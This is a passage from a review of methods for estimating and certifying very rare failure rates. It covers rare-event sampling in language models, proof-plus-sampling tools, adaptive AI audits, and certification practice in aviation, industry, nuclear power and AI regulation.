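For a group of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. Yang and colleagues warn that even when the correction factors look stable in a sample, the altered model may miss ways of failing that never appeared there. The largest model tested had 2.6 billion parameters, and each estimate holds only for a fixed prompt.

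*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples from the original model instead of an altered one, and devotes more of the sampling to partly written answers that look likely to lead to the event. This removes the problem of a badly altered model, but the tester still needs some way to recognise which partial answers are promising.

Finding failures therefore helps to estimate their frequency only if the tester also knows how many times more likely the search made them. Wu and Hilton note that any method of attacking a model can be used for importance sampling if the tester can calculate this ratio. Without this ratio, a successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures could be dangerous.

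### Proving most inputs safe and sampling the rest

A proof can cover every input of a certain kind, including inputs that no tester would ever try. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, combine proofs with sampling. To certify a failure rate of 1 in a billion by sampling alone, a tester needs about three billion runs without a failure, by the 3/n bound. But suppose a proof shows that the program can fail only on a share w of its inputs. If the program fails at rate r within that share, its overall failure rate is w × r, so r only has to be below 1 in a billion divided by w. The number of runs without a failure falls to

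3w × 1 billion,

as long as the tester draws all of them from the unproved share.

| Share of inputs without a proof | Clean runs needed to certify 1 in a billion |
|---|---|
| All | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | None |

Ray and Thakkar illustrate this with a simple safety monitor that receives mostly small numbers. It always reports "safe" for inputs below 50. It can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of the total, and only under a condition too complicated for the proof software to handle. An ordinary random test therefore nearly always uses an input on which the monitor cannot fail, while a test drawn from the larger inputs is about 175 times as informative. Certifying a failure rate of 1 in a billion would take about 17 million tests on these larger inputs.

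The tool DiSE finds these regions automatically. It splits the inputs according to the branches in the program's code and uses a solver to try to prove that all inputs in a region give the same result. If the solver fails, DiSE either splits the region further or runs the program on samples from it, whichever will reduce the remaining uncertainty more for the computation required. The final margin of error adds the statistical uncertainty in the sampled regions to the full share of any region that has neither a proof nor a sample. The resulting interval contains the true rate with the stated confidence, no matter when the tool stops.

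In one experiment, DiSE needed about 520 runs to determine whether a failure rate was above or below a limit very close to it, while ordinary sampling was still inconclusive after 200,000. On 126 programs from a public collection, DiSE found the exact rate for 59. But its typical margin of error on that collection was 0.3%, compared with 0.05% for ordinary sampling, because many of the programs had rates near zero, which sampling handles well. The savings for 1 in a billion were calculated, not measured in an experiment. A tool that may stop at any time also needs somewhat more runs than the table gives.

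The guarantee also assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each input occurs in use. Suppose the tester estimates that the unproved inputs make up 1 in a million uses, and 3,000 of them run without a failure. The failure rate among them is then below 1 in 1,000, so the tester certifies an overall failure rate below 1 in a billion. If those inputs actually make up 1 in 1,000 uses, the same results only support a bound of 1 in a million.

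DiSE handles deterministic programs with whole-number inputs, and a random program fits if the tester treats its random seed as another input. Proving anything about a language model is much harder, so the method is easier to apply to the ordinary software around it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous commands. If a proof showed that the filter stops every dangerous command in all but 1 in 1,000 sessions, testers could concentrate on the remaining sessions and need a thousandth of the runs.

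### Audits that choose each test as they go

Human auditors rarely test at random. They look at the latest failure, choose the next case accordingly, and often stop after 10 to 50 cases because each answer takes an expert's time to grade. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such an audit can establish. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a chosen share of the total and on which the system scores below a chosen threshold. They then set up two hypotheses for the audit to test:

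- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's search will have settled on a failure mode by test number m.

To test the claim that the system has no failure mode, the auditor starts with $1 and bets against groups that look weak. Suppose the threshold is a 90% pass rate and the auditor bets that a group passes only 70% of the time. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each pass multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Three failures and one pass turn $1 into $21. If no failure mode exists, none of these bets is favourable. As in Wald's sequential test, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the cases and whenever the audit stops. An auditor who reaches $20 can therefore reject the claim at the 5% level.

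Establishing that a system passes takes longer than establishing that it fails. Zhou and colleagues prove that when the auditor's hypothesis is false, no valid procedure can reject it before test m with a probability above the permitted error rate, because the search might still find a failure mode later. From test m onwards, the auditor instead bets that the groups being tested meet the threshold. An auditor who bets on a perfect score needs 29 passes in a row for a threshold of 90%, and 2,995 for a threshold of 99.9%. A fixed plan with no failures also needs 2,995 passes for the 99.9% threshold, so choosing tests cleverly can expose a weakness quickly but does not reduce the number of tests needed to certify a very low failure rate.

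By itself, a pass shows only that this auditor's search did not end in a failure mode. It is also evidence about the whole system if the search is certain to converge eventually to a failure mode whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit. Some search methods from machine learning meet the condition, but an auditor cannot tell from this whether a particular m, such as 50, is large enough.

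Their experiments show that a weak search can mislead. They simulated a model that did poorly on some chemistry questions and audited it with several strategies. Strategies fixed in advance often passed the model. A pass correctly described the audit's result, but the model still had the weakness. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could expose it by testing 15 to 25 cases. In a test on real data, a system that extracted facts about patients' lives from clinical notes agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak categories without seeing the category labels.

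Even a perfect search could not rule out rare failures with the settings in these experiments, which counted only groups that made up at least 5% of inputs. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a system always fails on 1 input in 200 and on no others. Any group that makes up 5% of inputs can contain at most 10% failures, so the system has no failure mode and should pass, even though it would fail 500,000 times in 100 million uses. Auditors can require the search to cover smaller groups, but those are harder to find, and a search that uses only the model's answers may never find a hidden trigger.

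## What certifiers accept when the target rate cannot be tested

Regulators of aircraft, industrial plants and nuclear reactors have long set failure-rate targets that no feasible test can confirm. Regulators in these fields have settled on different ways to decide whether to approve a system.

### One in a billion flight hours

The US regulation on aircraft systems requires every catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's voluntary guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, interprets this as a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. The target applies to each way the systems could fail catastrophically, not to the aircraft as a whole.

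British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and blamed a tenth of them on the aircraft's systems, so they wanted systems to cause fewer than one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them. Each condition therefore had to occur less than once per billion hours, whether or not testing could confirm so low a rate.

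The FAA does not treat a calculated failure rate below the target as sufficient. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the calculated rate does not count if experience shows that the failure can happen. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, the agency accepts "development assurance", planned work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and finished product. The worse the effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

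The main software standard for this work is DO-178. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning from the current version that developing software to one of its levels does not imply a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that regulators required a very low failure rate, accepted that nobody could demonstrate it, and then approved the software by a method that fell far short of demonstrating it.

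Daniels and Tudor reply by citing the service record. After nearly 30 years, with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to DO-178B software failing to implement its requirements. This is substantial evidence. If the fleet flew a billion hours in that time without such a loss, the average rate would be below 3 in a billion per hour at 95% confidence. But the average covers many programs, and a new program could have a much higher rate.

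The record also leaves out accidents in which the requirements were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor had failed. Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should concentrate on writing better requirements. But these crashes still count as failures for anyone estimating how often a system will fail in use.

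### Butler and Finelli's infeasibility argument

Butler and Finelli of NASA asked what it would take to confirm such a rate by experiment. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission runs for 10 billion hours on average before it fails. If 10,000 copies ran at once, the first failure would come after 114 years on average. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this, the copies would have to run three times as long, about 340 years, without a failure.

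One shortcut they considered is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required rate, and the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, this projected wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

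Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote, so that the system fails only when at least two are wrong. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, any given pair will fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But suppose joint failures actually occur once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92% chance of revealing none. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is reliable enough.

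Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception for systems that receive very few inputs. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run ten a second, 16 days of testing covers as many inputs as the system would receive in 10 billion hours of use. They caution that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that checking the answers also takes time. Flight-control software reads ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at ten a second would be no faster than real use.

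### Integrity levels in industry

IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, assigns each safety function one of four integrity levels. Each level is a range of failure rates, measured per demand for systems that act only when needed and per hour for those that work continuously. An annex lists how much failure-free use existing software needs to qualify for each level. The table gives its figures as Daniels and Tudor reproduce them, with one apparent misprint corrected. (Their 99% figure for hours at level 1 is lower than the 95% figure.)

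| Level | Allowed failures per demand | Clean demands, 95% / 99% | Allowed dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% / 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 / 460 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million / 46 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million / 460 million |
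| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 / 460,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion / 4.6 billion |

These figures apply the 3/n and 4.6/n bounds to the strict end of each range. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) uses the lenient end, so its figures are ten times smaller. It describes a client who wants to use an operating system at level 3 because it has run for about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. That operating time is more than enough by the paper's table, but only a third of what the annex requires at 95% confidence.

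Ladkin and Littlewood reject the client's argument for a different reason. They had heard from assessors that many developers "put in the numbers" from past use and read off a level. The calculation is valid only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. For an operating system, one input is everything that arrives between start-up and shutdown, and when it arrives. Such a sequence hardly ever occurs twice, so they see no practical way to show that the condition holds.

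Even a small difference between the recorded use and the new use can matter. Some software stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the recorded use but sometimes occurs in a new installation, the software will fail there despite its failure-free record.

Daniels and Tudor go further and argue that failure statistics are the wrong tool for most software. In one of their examples, a program mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. This example is a reason not to treat consecutive hours as a random sample, but it does not show that statistical testing is useless. Testers who drew dates at random from the four-year cycle would have a 95% chance of finding the fault within about 4,400 tests.

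Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 sets a target failure rate for a safety function but does not require anyone to show that the software meets its share of that rate. It recommends development methods instead. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had adequately demonstrated the software's failure rate, though they thought such demonstrations should be routine.

### A limit on what reactor software may claim

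British nuclear guidance limited how much a safety analysis could rely on software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the analysis could never assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed. About 46,000 tests without a failure can support that rate at 99% confidence.

The plant as a whole may need far more reliability than its software is credited with. According to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), the protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, had to fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands. If the software is credited with a failure rate of only 1 in 10,000, other safeguards must handle all but 1 in 1,000 of the emergencies in which it fails. The operator in Littlewood and Wright's reactor example offered to show only that the software's failure rate was no worse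 than 1 in 1,000.

This approach gives the software a target that testers can reach, but someone must show that the other safeguards rarely fail in the same emergencies as the software. That is easier if the backup is simple and works differently, especially if its designers can justify a high probability that it is perfect. It is harder if the backup is another complex program, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

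### Other kinds of evidence

Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a system has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge can give it only even odds of running as long again before it fails. They then considered whether other evidence could support a stricter claim.

A company might cite its earlier products as evidence that a new one will meet the target. If a development method has met the target on all ten of its previous projects, Laplace's rule gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will do so again. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is far too high for a system whose failure could destroy an aircraft. The estimate also applies only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two projects are, such as building an automatic landing system and building electronic flight controls.

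Redundancy helps, but less than multiplying the versions' failure rates would suggest, partly because an input that causes one version to fail is often hard for the others too. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Using the same data, Les Hatton calculated that a vote among three versions would improve reliability by a factor of five to nine. That improvement is useful, but going from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in a billion hours would require a factor of 100,000.

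A formal proof could in principle close the whole gap. But the proof may contain an error, and finding one would not show whether the true failure rate was high or low. The specification may also not match reality. Mechanical engineers can allow for such mismatches by making a part stronger than it needs to be, but software has no clear equivalent. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no problem yet qualified.

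Other branches of engineering have done well by improving designs gradually, changing one weak part at a time and leaving each version in use long enough to build up a record. In some large software systems, however, reliability eventually stops improving because a repair is as likely to do harm as good. Many faults are also too rare to find this way. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

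Combining these kinds of evidence gives more confidence than any one of them alone. But Littlewood and Strigini argue that a good development record justifies only a moderately better prior, and that a feasible test then improves on that prior only moderately. They conclude that even if engineers built a system with an extremely low failure rate, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time.

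Their 2011 review found this message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, but the main doubts then become whether the simulation is realistic and whether the automatic checking of results is reliable. Proof tools had improved too, yet nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. The targets had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor, the UK EPR, had to fail on no more than one in a billion demands, a target a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's.

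They also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper, that it set a fixed limit of about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on the failure rates anyone can demonstrate. They replied that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that it would be absurd to apply the same one to a few lines of reactor code and to a national air traffic control network. If the evidence falls short, they wrote, society can refuse the system or accept a weaker requirement, at least at first. They regarded the second choice as a political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

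### Thresholds in AI rules

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developers have set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. It sets no general failure rate, confidence level or number of tests. The aviation regulation also gives no number for "extremely improbable", but the guidance that accompanies it does.

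In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers who sign it define measurable risk levels, mainly by what a model can do, and justify the risk they accept. They may express their risk estimates in words instead of numbers. The code also provides for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, but sets no maximum failure rate for them to check.

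OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as giving novices meaningful help with known biological weapons, and required that, before release, safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It did not translate "sufficiently" into a failure rate. An outside evaluator would need exact counts of failures and tests to calculate one, and Kaur found these for only one result across the reports of nine developers.
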